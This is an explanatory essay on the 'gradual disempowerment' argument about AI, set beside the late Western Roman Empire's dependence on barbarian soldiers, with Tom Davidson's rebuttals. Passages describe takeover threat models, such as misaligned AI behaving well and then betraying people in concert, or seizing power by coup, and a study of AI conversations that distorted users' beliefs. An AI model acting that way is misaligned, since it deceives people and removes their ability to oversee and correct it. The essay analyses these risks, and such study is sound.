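# Gradual human disempowerment through delegation to AI, compared with the late Roman Empire's dependence on barbarian soldiers

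## What gradual disempowerment means, and how the Western Roman Empire ended

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden seizure of power. The term raises the question of whether people can lose control through a series of sensible handovers, none of which is decisive on its own. A firm that lets software choose its suppliers because the software chooses better can defend that decision, and so can a ministry that lets a model sort its benefit claims for much the same reason.

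Historians have argued for more than two centuries about a case with some resemblance to this one. The Western Roman Empire came to rely on barbarian soldiers, and during the fifth century it lost its provinces, its army and finally its emperor. ("Barbarian" was the Roman word for people from outside the Empire; many historians now use it as a neutral label.)

### The terms

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI without an adversary or a single moment of defeat. Organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper or better than the people it replaces, and those that hold back lose ground to those that do not. Eventually people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper contrasts this with the more familiar story of an AI takeover, in which AI systems whose aims differ from those of their makers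 behave well for a time, then exploit a jump in capability, or betray people in concert, to gain an irreversible advantage.

That end state comes in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than today, but their share in economic and political decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy or other necessities, even though the economy looks rich by standard measures. Both differ from power concentration, in which control passes to a small group of people but humans still hold it.

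Delegation means giving another party the authority to carry out a function or make a decision while keeping the formal right to direct it. A shopper who lets an app fill the weekly grocery basket has delegated a decision, but can still remove items the app picked. That formal right can remain in law after the delegator has lost the practical ability to use it. Most of the argument about both AI and Rome concerns this gap between legal right and practical ability.

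People keep control of institutions in two ways. Explicit control is the influence they exert on purpose by voting, buying, striking or giving orders. A shopper exerts it by refusing to buy coffee from a brand whose growers are badly paid. Implicit control is the influence people have because institutions need their work, taxes, obedience or military service. A café has to offer wages and hours that its staff will accept, or it cannot open, so the staff influence it even if they never think of it that way. Kulveit and colleagues, who call implicit control "implicit alignment", suspect that it matters more than explicit control and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

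Military service is on that list, and Roman citizens had given up most of their part in it long before the Goths arrived. *The Romans Demilitarised*, a study based on the sixth-century historian Procopius, describes a change that took centuries. Under the emperors, fighting stopped being a citizen's duty and became the trade of professionals, many of them from the frontier provinces or the sons of veterans. By the late fourth century, when the Empire's survival was in doubt, paid soldiers were wholly responsible for its defence. Some were natives of the Empire and some were barbarians from inside or beyond its borders. The reliance on barbarians added to the earlier handover from citizens to professionals.

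### The West from 376 to 476

In the fourth century the Empire reached from Britain to the upper Euphrates, and two or more emperors often ruled it together. The eastern half outlived the crisis by many centuries. The dates below cover the western half and the eastern events that started its troubles.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 376 | Gothic groups, displaced by upheavals connected with the Huns, reach the Danube and ask for asylum. The eastern emperor Valens admits some of them. |
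| 378 | The Goths, now in revolt, kill Valens at Adrianople and destroy about two-thirds of his elite field army. |
| 382 | The emperor Theodosius I makes peace with the Goths, who remain inside the Empire. |
| 395 | Theodosius dies. His young sons divide the Empire, Arcadius taking the East and Honorius the West. |
| about 406 | Vandals, Alans and Sueves cross the Rhine into Gaul. |
| 410 | Goths under Alaric sack the city of Rome. |
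| 418 | The western government settles the Goths in Aquitaine, in south-western Gaul, after negotiations that began in 416. |
| 439 | The Vandals take Carthage, and with it the West's richest provinces. |
| 468 | A great expedition, sent mainly from the East, fails to recover Africa from the Vandals. |
| 476 | Odoacer, a barbarian commander in Italy, deposes the emperor Romulus Augustulus and sends the imperial regalia to Constantinople. |

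The groups in a list like this were less unified and stable than it suggests. The Tervingi and the Greuthungi, two separate Gothic groups, came to the Danube in 376. The historian Peter Heather, in *Visigoths and the fall of Rome*, points out that Valens admitted only the Tervingi and tried to keep out the Greuthungi, while his field army was away in the East preparing for war with Persia. The people later writers call the Visigoths formed only in the 390s, on Roman soil under Alaric, and took in many more followers during his Italian campaigns. The Goths who received Aquitaine in 418 were therefore not simply those who had made peace in 382. Rome had already had to make new terms with Alaric's followers in 397, after they had plundered the Balkans for two years.

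Historians disagree even about whether the peace of 382 involved a formal treaty. Michael Kulikowski has argued that it did not, while Heather thinks the evidence for one is overwhelming. Either way, the Goths stayed, and many of them fought for Theodosius.

The closing date of 476 is a convention too. Julius Nepos, an earlier western emperor driven out of Italy, kept his claim to the title until his death in 480. Wijnendaele, in *Generalissimos and Warlords in the Late Roman West*, would put the real break in 461, when the general Ricimer executed the emperor Majorian. Majorian was the last western emperor to hold the allegiance of the troops in Italy, Gaul, Dalmatia and Spain at the same time. After his death, the armies of Gaul and Dalmatia refused to recognise Ricimer's candidate, and for the next fifteen years the emperors in Italy governed little beyond it.

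This was a century of nearly constant war, which makes it an awkward match for a theory about quiet replacement. Still, the western state survived the deaths at Adrianople and the sack of Rome, and no single battle transferred power from emperors to kings. Historians disagree over whether reliance on barbarian troops, invasion and the taxes lost to it, or the Romans' own civil wars drove these events.

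### Who served Rome

The term "barbarian soldiers" covers people in very different positions. Ruchesi (2016), in *Los bucellarii y el Imperio Romano*, sorts them into treaty troops, frontier troops, settled communities that owed recruits, and private retainers. For a comparison with delegation, it is useful to group them by who gave them orders, which puts the barbarians in frontier garrisons with those in the regular regiments.

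Regular recruits of barbarian birth enlisted in the Roman army itself and drew Roman pay under officers whom the emperor appointed, some of them also barbarians. After Adrianople, Theodosius badly needed men. McMahon (2014), in *The Foederati, the Phoideratoi, and the Symmachoi of the Late Antique East*, thinks he probably put Goths into existing units and also formed new regular regiments from them, such as the Visi and the Tervingi. Such a career could lead to high command. Arbogast, who commanded the western army in the early 390s, was a barbarian by origin, and Stilicho, who dominated the western court from 395 to 408, had a Vandal father.

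The *laeti* were communities of barbarian families who received land inside the Empire from the government, chiefly in Gaul as far as the records show, and had to supply recruits in return. Roman prefects supervised them. It is unclear whether their sons usually formed their own units or joined the common pool of recruits. A law of 400 suggests the pool, because it lists Alamannic and Sarmatian *laeti* alongside the sons of veterans as men a general might enlist. Ancient writers and laws use at least five words for such settlers, and nobody is sure how far their meanings overlapped.

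Federates, in Latin *foederati*, fought under a treaty. Typically a barbarian leader promised men and the emperor promised pay, supplies or land. The terms varied with the group and the emergency. Federates ranged from hired bands, such as the Huns of Uldin, who helped Stilicho defeat the Gothic invader Radagaisus in 406, to the Goths of Aquitaine, who had a territory and a king. McMahon warns that the evidence does not show that every Gothic contingent after 382 served under its own leaders, as textbooks often say federates did. Alaric spent years competing for a place in the Roman military hierarchy.

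The *bucellarii*, or "biscuit-eaters", apparently named for eating better bread than ordinary soldiers, were the private guards of generals and high officials. They included both Romans and barbarians, and they also fought beside regular units when their employer went on campaign, but they were loyal first to him. Wijnendaele relates that when Stilicho fell in 408, his former client Sarus, a Gothic nobleman, kept several hundred retainers together in Italy and acted independently for almost two years.

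Men moved between these positions, sometimes quickly. After defeating Radagaisus, Stilicho took a large part of his warrior elite into Roman service. Two years later Stilicho was dead, and a large body of barbarian soldiers left the western army for Alaric. Heather believes most of them were Radagaisus's former warriors. If so, they went from invading the empire to serving in its army to joining Alaric's Goths within about three years.

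The comparison with AI goes wrong if it treats different kinds of soldiers as one group. A Frank in a regular regiment worked inside a chain of command that the state ran, paid for and could reorganise. The nearest AI parallel is a system that does a job within an organisation whose managers can still replace it. The emperor had to bargain with a federate king, because the king could take his followers elsewhere. The parallel there would be a supplier or a system that keeps its own means of acting. The *bucellarii* raise a third worry, concentration of power, because they strengthened one Roman magnate against another. Alaric's revolts are therefore poor evidence against barbarian regulars, just as a finding that those regulars fought loyally would be little evidence about Alaric's followers.

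### How the meaning of "foederati" shifted

The word *foederati*, from *foedus* (treaty), can be confusing because its meaning changed. Under the Republic it referred to cities and peoples, many of them Italian, whose treaties obliged them to help defend Rome but did not make them Roman citizens. Most of the Italian allies received citizenship after 90 BC, and under the emperors the word came to refer mainly to client kingdoms and peoples on the frontier, which Rome subsidized in exchange for military help.

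Fourth-century writers used this vocabulary loosely. Ammianus Marcellinus, a former officer and the best historian of the period, applied it to many kinds of agreement, including the one that got the emperor Jovian's army out of Persia in 363, which did not make the Romans Persia's hired soldiers. Two fifth-century laws also mention *foederati* without defining the term. The first, issued in 406 while Radagaisus was in Italy, called on slaves to enlist, and mentioned in particular the slaves of soldiers and of *foederati*. The second, from 443, forbade frontier commanders in the East to make deductions from the subsidies owed to Saracen *foederati*.

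At about the same time, the word *foederati* was beginning to mean something else. Olympiodorus, a Greek historian who wrote in the second quarter of the fifth century, reported that in Honorius's reign the name applied to "a diverse and mixed body of men". He may have meant Romans and barbarians together, or several barbarian peoples in one force; the surviving fragment is too short to tell. Procopius, a century later, was clearer. He wrote that only barbarians had once served as *foederati*, and that they had joined the Romans as equals, without having been defeated. In his own day, he added, there was "nothing to prevent anyone from assuming this name".

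McMahon, who collected the Greek uses of the word *foederati*, concludes that the *phoideratoi* (its Greek form) of the sixth century were an elite regular unit. Justinian's laws list them beside other classes of soldier and mention their administrative officer. The *Strategikon*, a military handbook attributed to the emperor Maurice, puts them at the front and centre of the battle line. By then, barbarian allies of the old sort were called *symmachoi*. Some modern historians have treated the sixth-century regiments and the fourth-century allies as one institution, and so have mistakenly used evidence about a disciplined part of the eastern army to describe Gothic treaty groups in the West. McMahon doubts that any single definition could fit every case. Wijnendaele cautions that, for the 450s, writers often describe all the peoples around the shrinking western state as barbarian *foederati*,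 not always correctly.

The middle sense matters most for the late Western Empire. It refers to barbarian groups who fought for Rome by treaty, often under their own leaders.

### Why the evidence is thin

Almost everything written about these soldiers comes from Romans who had their own interests. The orator Themistius had to present the peace of 382 as good policy because Theodosius had failed to break up the Goths by force. Jordanes, writing in the sixth century, wanted to show a long and respectable series of agreements between emperors and Gothic kings. Accounts of fellow Romans were no more reliable. The Spanish bishop Hydatius saw Aegidius, the rebel general in Gaul after 461, as a champion of Roman order, while Sidonius Apollinaris, a Gallic aristocrat who knew the region's affairs, never mentioned him in a large body of writing.

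Agreement among the ancient authors may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Elton (1990), in *Aspects of Defence in Roman Europe*, shows that Jerome and the court poet Claudian derived their descriptions of the Huns from Ammianus, so the three accounts count as only one source. Archaeology can correct some stereotypes, but it cannot distinguish one barbarian people from another, because the same types of brooches and pots turn up on both sides of any political boundary.

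The numbers are even less certain. Modern estimates of the fourth-century army range from about 400,000 men to over a million. Some scholars have suggested that the groups that crossed the Rhine in 406 were all-male warbands of no more than about 1,000 warriors each, while Heather prefers groups of a few tens of thousands, including women and children. Which of these figures is right largely determines whether the newcomers could have broken the western state or only profited from its weakness.

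The *Notitia Dignitatum*, an official list of the Empire's civil and military offices and the regiments under each command, is the only document that looks like hard administrative data. It gives no troop strengths, pages are missing, and centuries of copying have added mistakes. The eastern half reflects the situation around 395 and the western half perhaps 420 or 425, so the two do not describe the same army. The western lists may well include posts that had already lapsed when they were compiled. Regimental names are misleading too, since the *Notitia* lists the Visi and the Tervingi, but nobody knows how long either regiment kept recruiting Goths. Estimates of how much of the western field army disappeared after 395 depend largely on this list and vary with the date a historian gives it.

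## The case that delegation alone can take control away from people

Evidence is even harder to find for gradual disempowerment than for Rome, where few records survive, because most of it has not happened yet. The case for worrying about it is a chain of claims, and measurements support only some of them. Kulveit and colleagues set out the chain in six steps. They call an economy, culture, government or AI system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want.

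| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, whose results broadly satisfy human preferences, though nothing guarantees this. | Partly measured |
| 2 | Two things keep the systems aligned: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' need for human work and thought. | Argued from historical research; nobody has measured which matters more |
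| 3 | If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of control weaken and the results may drift away from what people want. | Argued; oil-funded states offer a partial test |
| 4 | Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. | Argued from present-day examples |
| 5 | The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the rest. | Past cases documented; the prediction about AI argued |
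| 6 | If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive. | Argued; a forecast |

People could lose control by delegating to AI even if no AI disobeys anyone. In *Will AI make us obsolete?*, an article for The Guardian Weekly, Duvenaud (2025) argues that if AI and robotics keep improving, people will become obsolete by default, without any plot. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume this continued improvement. The machine-learning conference ICML published the six-step argument in July 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which Duvenaud wrote with five co-authors. Position papers defend a view and need not report experiments.

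Parts of the argument are older. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction though no single person or machine causes it. Competition drives events in these stories, and would still do so if different firms or systems were involved. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of what has made institutions serve people at all, and so of what AI might remove.

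### Why a government that needs its people treats them better

The argument depends heavily on step 2. Kulveit and colleagues think people have money mainly because they can do useful work, and have the vote partly because states needed them. If money and the vote didn't depend on being needed, people could hand over any amount of work and still keep governments and firms attentive by voting and spending.

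The political half of this argument draws on two social scientists. Charles Tilly's 1990 history of European states traced how rulers came to depend on their subjects for labour, taxes and military service. That dependence pushed states towards more inclusive and responsive institutions, because a king who wanted an army had to bargain with the people who could pay for it and serve in it. Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) describes a similar dependence in everyday taxation. No government can afford to force every taxpayer to pay, so it collects most of its revenue from people who comply without being forced, and it has to keep them willing. Autocrats need less consent, but even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services.

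"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in August 2025 and published in January 2026. He said he would not be very frightened of a government of machines if people remained indispensable in some important roles, but would be much more frightened of a human government that could do without them.

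Duvenaud's historical example is Prussia, which he takes from the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In the eighteenth century, massed infantry with muskets became more effective than older armies, and it needed men with some education. The Prussian elite disliked the idea of schooling commoners, but military competition forced them to do it. Duvenaud suggests this process could reverse once armies no longer need commoners. However, Prussia's kings educated their subjects long before 1848 and ruled without an elected national parliament until then, so the army's needs alone can't explain Prussian democracy.

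Oil-funded states come closer to a test. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it lives on income from a resource such as oil, and so depends less on what its citizens earn. Kulveit and colleagues write that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can spend the oil money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Duvenaud's modern example is Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of the royal family hold comfortable posts with few duties and have little opportunity to cause political trouble.

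He also names Norway, where an already strong democratic government committed itself to sharing the oil wealth. Norway's example suggests that a government that no longer needs taxes from its citizens can neglect them but doesn't have to, and that institutions built beforehand can last for decades at least. Even Saudi Arabia tests only part of step 3, because its government, like every other so far, still relies on people, including soldiers, police and clerks.

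Some who borrow the comparison overstate it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which calls for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are well off by world standards but have little say in government. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

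The later Roman emperors had largely stopped relying on ordinary citizens to fight, but they still needed those citizens' taxes to pay the soldiers.

### Wages, officials and soldiers

People earn most of their money by working, and firms make what those people will buy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, the income goes to whoever owns or runs the AI, and firms will make what those new buyers want. Strikes also lose their force, since an employer who can run a warehouse without its staff has little reason to negotiate with them. The two statistics show how much the economy depends on people now, but they are not evidence that this dependence is ending.

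Economists usually answer predictions of mass unemployment by saying that there is always more useful work to do. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can profitably do what they are least bad at while the machine does the rest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks it fails in practice, because employing anyone takes effort. Few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that the wage a person could earn might fall below the cost of feeding them. In a workplace built around AI, a human worker could even do more harm than good, by slowing the machines down and making errors that the machines must correct.

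Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period. Wages rise at first because machines make everything else cheap and the few tasks that still need a person become the bottleneck. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. The model's timing is an assumption, but the model is useful as a warning that several years of rising wages would not rule out a bad outcome.

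Government work raises a different problem, because officials have to interpret laws to apply them. A benefits officer decides whether a late form counts and a judge decides what a vague clause means, and either can soften a rule that would do obvious harm. Kulveit and colleagues see this discretion as one of the things that tie governments to human values. But it can be a nuisance to a ruler, because officials take bribes, build their own followings and sometimes resist orders on principle. An AI system that works as intended would do none of this. A government could therefore replace its officials with AI for respectable reasons, such as less corruption and quicker service, and lose the people who might have resisted its orders.

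Legislators might also delegate, first asking an AI system what a bill should contain, then letting it write the bill, and eventually asking it what existing law means. If statutes became too complex for people to follow unaided, citizens would need AI to find out their own rights, and a committee would need a second system's help to check the first one's work. Duvenaud expects some politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He thinks voters may well feel better represented as a result, at least in the short run, because good politicians already rely heavily on advisers. This is conjecture. Most voters have never read the statutes that govern them, so complexity cannot be the whole danger, but a legislature whose own members could not follow the law without a machine would be new.

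Soldiers and police restrain a government because they may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it badly mistreats the groups it recruits from. Individuals can also refuse particular orders. An automated force would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let the state break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter. Duvenaud notes that if someone announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people who know soldiers can call them to check. Whoever held the administrator's password would command a robot army, and nobody else could easily tell who that was.

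*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to war between states. It credits human control with helping to avert nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could leave any room for that kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country might do well to insist that its *adversaries* keep people in command. This literature less often mentions that soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd can also refuse to obey an elected government, which is how many coups have begun.

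### Why people would hand the work over anyway

In this account, people lose control without wanting to. Managers adopt AI because a rival that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments moves faster than one that waits for a meeting. The rival can also copy a working system and run it day and night without paying a minimum wage or payroll contributions. Governments face the same pressure from other governments. Duvenaud thinks social disapproval will eventually push in the same direction. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people do, a hospital that lets a person operate will look reckless.

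Expecting AI to take over a job can do harm before AI is able to do it, because people stop investing in the human skills the job requires. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects software to translate legal contracts within ten years will not spend five of them learning to do it, and a law firm with the same expectation will not pay for the training. Translators then become scarce, and the firm needs the software even if it turns out worse than everyone hoped. Duvenaud describes the investor's view as "no alpha in humans", where alpha means returns above the market's. The mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues' paper does not measure it.

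Researchers have studied the narrower question of how well people check the AI they already use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects several such studies. Users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, and people have always used them with human colleagues, but they matter more when the reviewer is the last person involved.

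*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, looked for cases in which a user's beliefs, values or actions diverged from reality or from what the user really valued. It found such cases, and users tended to rate those conversations favourably. The study does not treat deference to AI as harmful in itself. It connects its findings to gradual disempowerment through a stage that Kulveit and colleagues discuss only briefly, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone. If the assistants have distorted their users' values, those values would spread through the economy because these human-AI teams are efficient. That link is a hypothesis; the study observed individuals in conversation, not institutions losing their need for people.

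*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a second way for delegation to become permanent. In its account, AI starts with emails and administrative chores, then manages projects and departments, and later runs supply chains too complex for any person to follow. Each step speeds up business, so keeping up requires more AI. In time people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and switching the systems off would take away their livelihoods, just as shutting down a power grid would do immense harm. Armed forces also become unable to give up AI, because a country that removed it from its military would be at the mercy of one that had not. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command and control. That advice is hard to refuse if their premise about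 rivals is right, which is why they expect dependence to grow.

Their mechanism differs from the one in the six steps. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people will be unable to do without AI. The power grid shows that this kind of dependence can be harmless. Modern societies cannot function without electricity, yet regulators still set the terms on which companies supply it, partly because a grid does not make decisions about anything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence need not produce disempowerment, and that the danger begins when people permanently lose any realistic means of challenging or revising the arrangements.

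### Illustration: two firms and a small difference in growth

An example with invented growth rates illustrates the competitive part of the argument. Two firms start at the same size. The reviewing firm, where people check every decision, grows by 5% a year, and the delegating firm, where AI decides, grows by 8%. After *t* years, the delegating firm's share of their combined size is 1.08^t ÷ (1.05^t + 1.08^t).

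| Year | Reviewing firm | Delegating firm | Delegating firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 64% |
| 50 | 11.5 | 46.9 | 80% |

After 50 years the reviewing firm is more than eleven times its original size, and its staff might reasonably feel that things are going well, but it has become a small part of the whole.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the growth rates. At 5% and 6%, the delegating firm would hold only 62% after 50 years. The gap also has to last. If the reviewing firm matched its rival's growth from year 10, the split would stay at 57 to 43. A single mistake in year 20 that destroyed 43% of the delegating firm would make the two equal again, so human review may be worth the slower growth if it prevents rare disasters. But real markets can move faster than this, because investors shift their money to the faster firm, and the slower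 one may lose its customers and close.

A rule or a subsidy could stop the divergence. If the law made both firms review every decision, both would grow at 5% and stay equal, but after 50 years their combined size would be about 60% smaller than without the rule. With a subsidy, the delegating firm might pay the reviewing firm 1.5% of its size each year. If this lowered one firm's growth rate and raised the other's by 1.5 percentage points, both would grow at 6.5%, and their combined size after 50 years would be about 20% smaller than without the subsidy. A transfer that equalised growth only from year 20 would keep the firms' shares at 64% and 36%.

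Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of both kinds, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that imposes one alone may fall behind others. In the example, a third firm in another country, growing at 8% and paying nothing, would overtake the other two.

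The arithmetic doesn't account for who controls the delegating firm. If its shareholders can still replace the AI and choose how to spend the profits, the firm's growing share hurts the reviewing firm's staff and owners but not people in general. Some critics of the argument expect owners with obedient AI to keep that power.

### How a loss in one place weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which economies, governments and cultures check one another can spread harm just as easily. Voters might respond to a loss of control in the economy by taxing AI firms, for instance, but those firms could use their profits to sway legislation and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some kinds of regulation, and they can spend more on doing so as they grow richer.

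Fixing one weakness can also create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI firms to pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would depend on AI for its revenue, as an oil state depends on oil. A tax meant to protect people from economic loss would therefore help to weaken their political control. This is the most original part of the argument, and I think Norway is most directly relevant here, because Norwegians kept control of a government that could have lived off its oil.

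Duvenaud expects politics to worsen under such an arrangement. If people can become richer only by persuading the government to pay their own group more, many of those without jobs will campaign full-time. Governments would then have a motive to restrict protest and less reason not to, since they would no longer need people to move about freely and go to work. Wiblin pointed out that, on this account, citizens lose power because they have become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed. This is a guess about how governments would react, and a democracy might equally give millions of campaigners what they ask for.

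The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so any that ruined those people tended to die out with them. AI can now write, recommend and repeat material itself, which would weaken that limit. Step 4 applies here too, because the market already rewards clickbait that viewers regret watching, and better AI would make clickbait more effective. Duvenaud's example of a cultural force that nobody planned dates from August 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o and users who had grown attached to it protested so strongly that the company could not ignore them. He takes this as a sign that people will one day campaign for resources to go to AI. But it was also an example of explicit control working, since customers complained and the company listened.

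### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence shrinks, requires fewer assumptions than absolute disempowerment. AI-run activity only has to grow faster than the part of the economy that people direct, as in the example of the two firms. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have more ways to make and share art than before but remain marginal within the surrounding states.

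Absolute disempowerment requires something to become scarce. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people might first enjoy a long period of cheap goods and excellent services, before the machine economy grew large enough to compete with them for land or power. A family living on one acre might then look "criminally decadent" to those who could use the same land and energy to run millions of digital minds. Wiblin objected that the rest of the solar system holds vastly more resources than the Earth, so leaving people their share would require giving up very little. Duvenaud replied that someone has to make that promise and be able to enforce it. Without a common authority, neighbors of the last human settlement would still gain by expanding into it.

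Duvenaud doubts that ownership, the most obvious protection, is a strong one. His example is the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. By his own account they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, so they are a good example only of relative disempowerment. He also admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share of the machine economy's income forever.

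In the interview highlights that Wiblin posted, Duvenaud nonetheless puts the chance of a very bad outcome by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has gone. The figure covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual loss of control. He thinks the most likely path combines them, with people gradually losing touch with the state and the army before a coup or a misaligned AI takes away what control they have left. The estimate also depends heavily on his values. He said it would drop to 5% or 10% if he thought a future of flourishing competition among other kinds of beings was a good one.

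Better measurement would help separate the forecast from the values. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. One of them, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud calls the underlying claims "very vague" and hard to make precise, because measuring a group's influence means establishing what the group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else.

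## The case that people stay in charge if AI does what they want

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that firms and governments may neglect people they no longer need. But he points out that someone will still own the firms and run the governments. If AI does what those people want, they stay in charge, and the result is power concentration. If it doesn't, the AI is misaligned, which safety researchers already worry about. Davidson knows of no version of the six-step argument that avoids both outcomes and is about as likely as an AI takeover or a coup. He can imagine coherent stories in which everyone loses power to AI that works as intended, but he guesses they are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His estimate comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of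 days with the paper.

Jan Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments on the post, and the two sides turned out to mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among those wants reasonably well. He thinks people could lose control even to AI like that. He would accept that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment if "aligned" meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson thinks even Kulveit's weaker kind of alignment would remove most of the danger.

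### Owners and their income

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence when they lose their wages. Davidson replies that if AI does all the work without wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They need no special skill to keep up, because AI can invest for them, much as a venture capital fund invests people's money now. Competition needn't force them out either, because an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds.

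Davidson expects that AI systems would save little even if they earned wages. Copies are cheap to make, so more and more of them would compete for the same work until each earned barely enough to pay for the computers it ran on. Governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that the same reasoning would prove that no company can grow, since competition pushes revenue down towards costs. But some companies earn a surplus, invest it and gain a lasting advantage. The tax might also be hard to collect, because an organisation run by AI could blur the line between what it consumes and what it invests. Davidson agreed that this was a distinctive problem that could arise even if AI earned no wages.

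Kulveit's main reply is that property depends on the state. A share has value because courts and police will enforce the owner's claim to it, and in a world without wages people would depend far more on that enforcement. Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it completely. A co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. People who lived on dividends would be in the pensioner's position.

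Good investments may also be closed to most people. In 2025 most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. The English aristocrats whom Duvenaud described in Wiblin's interview had less reason to miss out on the new industrial wealth. But a rule that excludes small investors would exclude AI systems at least as strictly, so it favours the people who already have access.

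Davidson concedes that all this points strongly towards concentrated wealth, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. His economic argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that everyone loses, but a much weaker answer to the claim that most people do. He suggests that the state could tax AI to give everyone a sum of money, which they would have to invest and could draw only the interest from. People would then have an income that didn't need a government's approval each year, though every later government would have to leave the money alone.

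### What the owners would want

If people keep most of the money, Davidson expects them to keep control of culture too. AI may produce most of the films, news and arguments, but people will choose which to pay for. He admits that some products will exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects the people who fall for them to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing.

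Kulveit argued that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when they come from culture. Whoever makes most of what people read and watch also influences what they will want next. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States. The people who run them have almost no economic power and earn most of their income from the posts, yet they affect what some extremely rich readers think. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. A co-author replied that people also own today's clickbait operations, and run them for the money.

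Another participant in the discussion was more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostility because few writers who flattered aristocrats were as witty. AI could end that shortage of talented writers. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, they might make it about as engaging as the other 99%, and readers who found it more appealing would choose it. This assumes that readers would come across it.

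Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle the matter. Davidson eventually accepted that culture might go wrong, though he found none of the proposed mechanisms very convincing. His original claim looks too strong, because money lets people get what they want but does little to protect them from changes in what they want.

### Whom a government's AI would serve

Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the top could lose control. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he estimates that dozens of people control them. These people want to keep their power, and AI could warn them if they were losing it. If a ministry's AI began to work against the minister, the minister would presumably have the AI's goals changed.

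Kulveit thinks large institutions rarely work this way. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it, and the institution's AI would serve it too. If the US government's AI systems were aligned to the government as a whole, officials would approve whatever the systems produced, and no human would have much real power. If the systems were instead aligned to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that. He also doubts that formal power will continue to bring real power, and cites the many things British officials do in the king's name.

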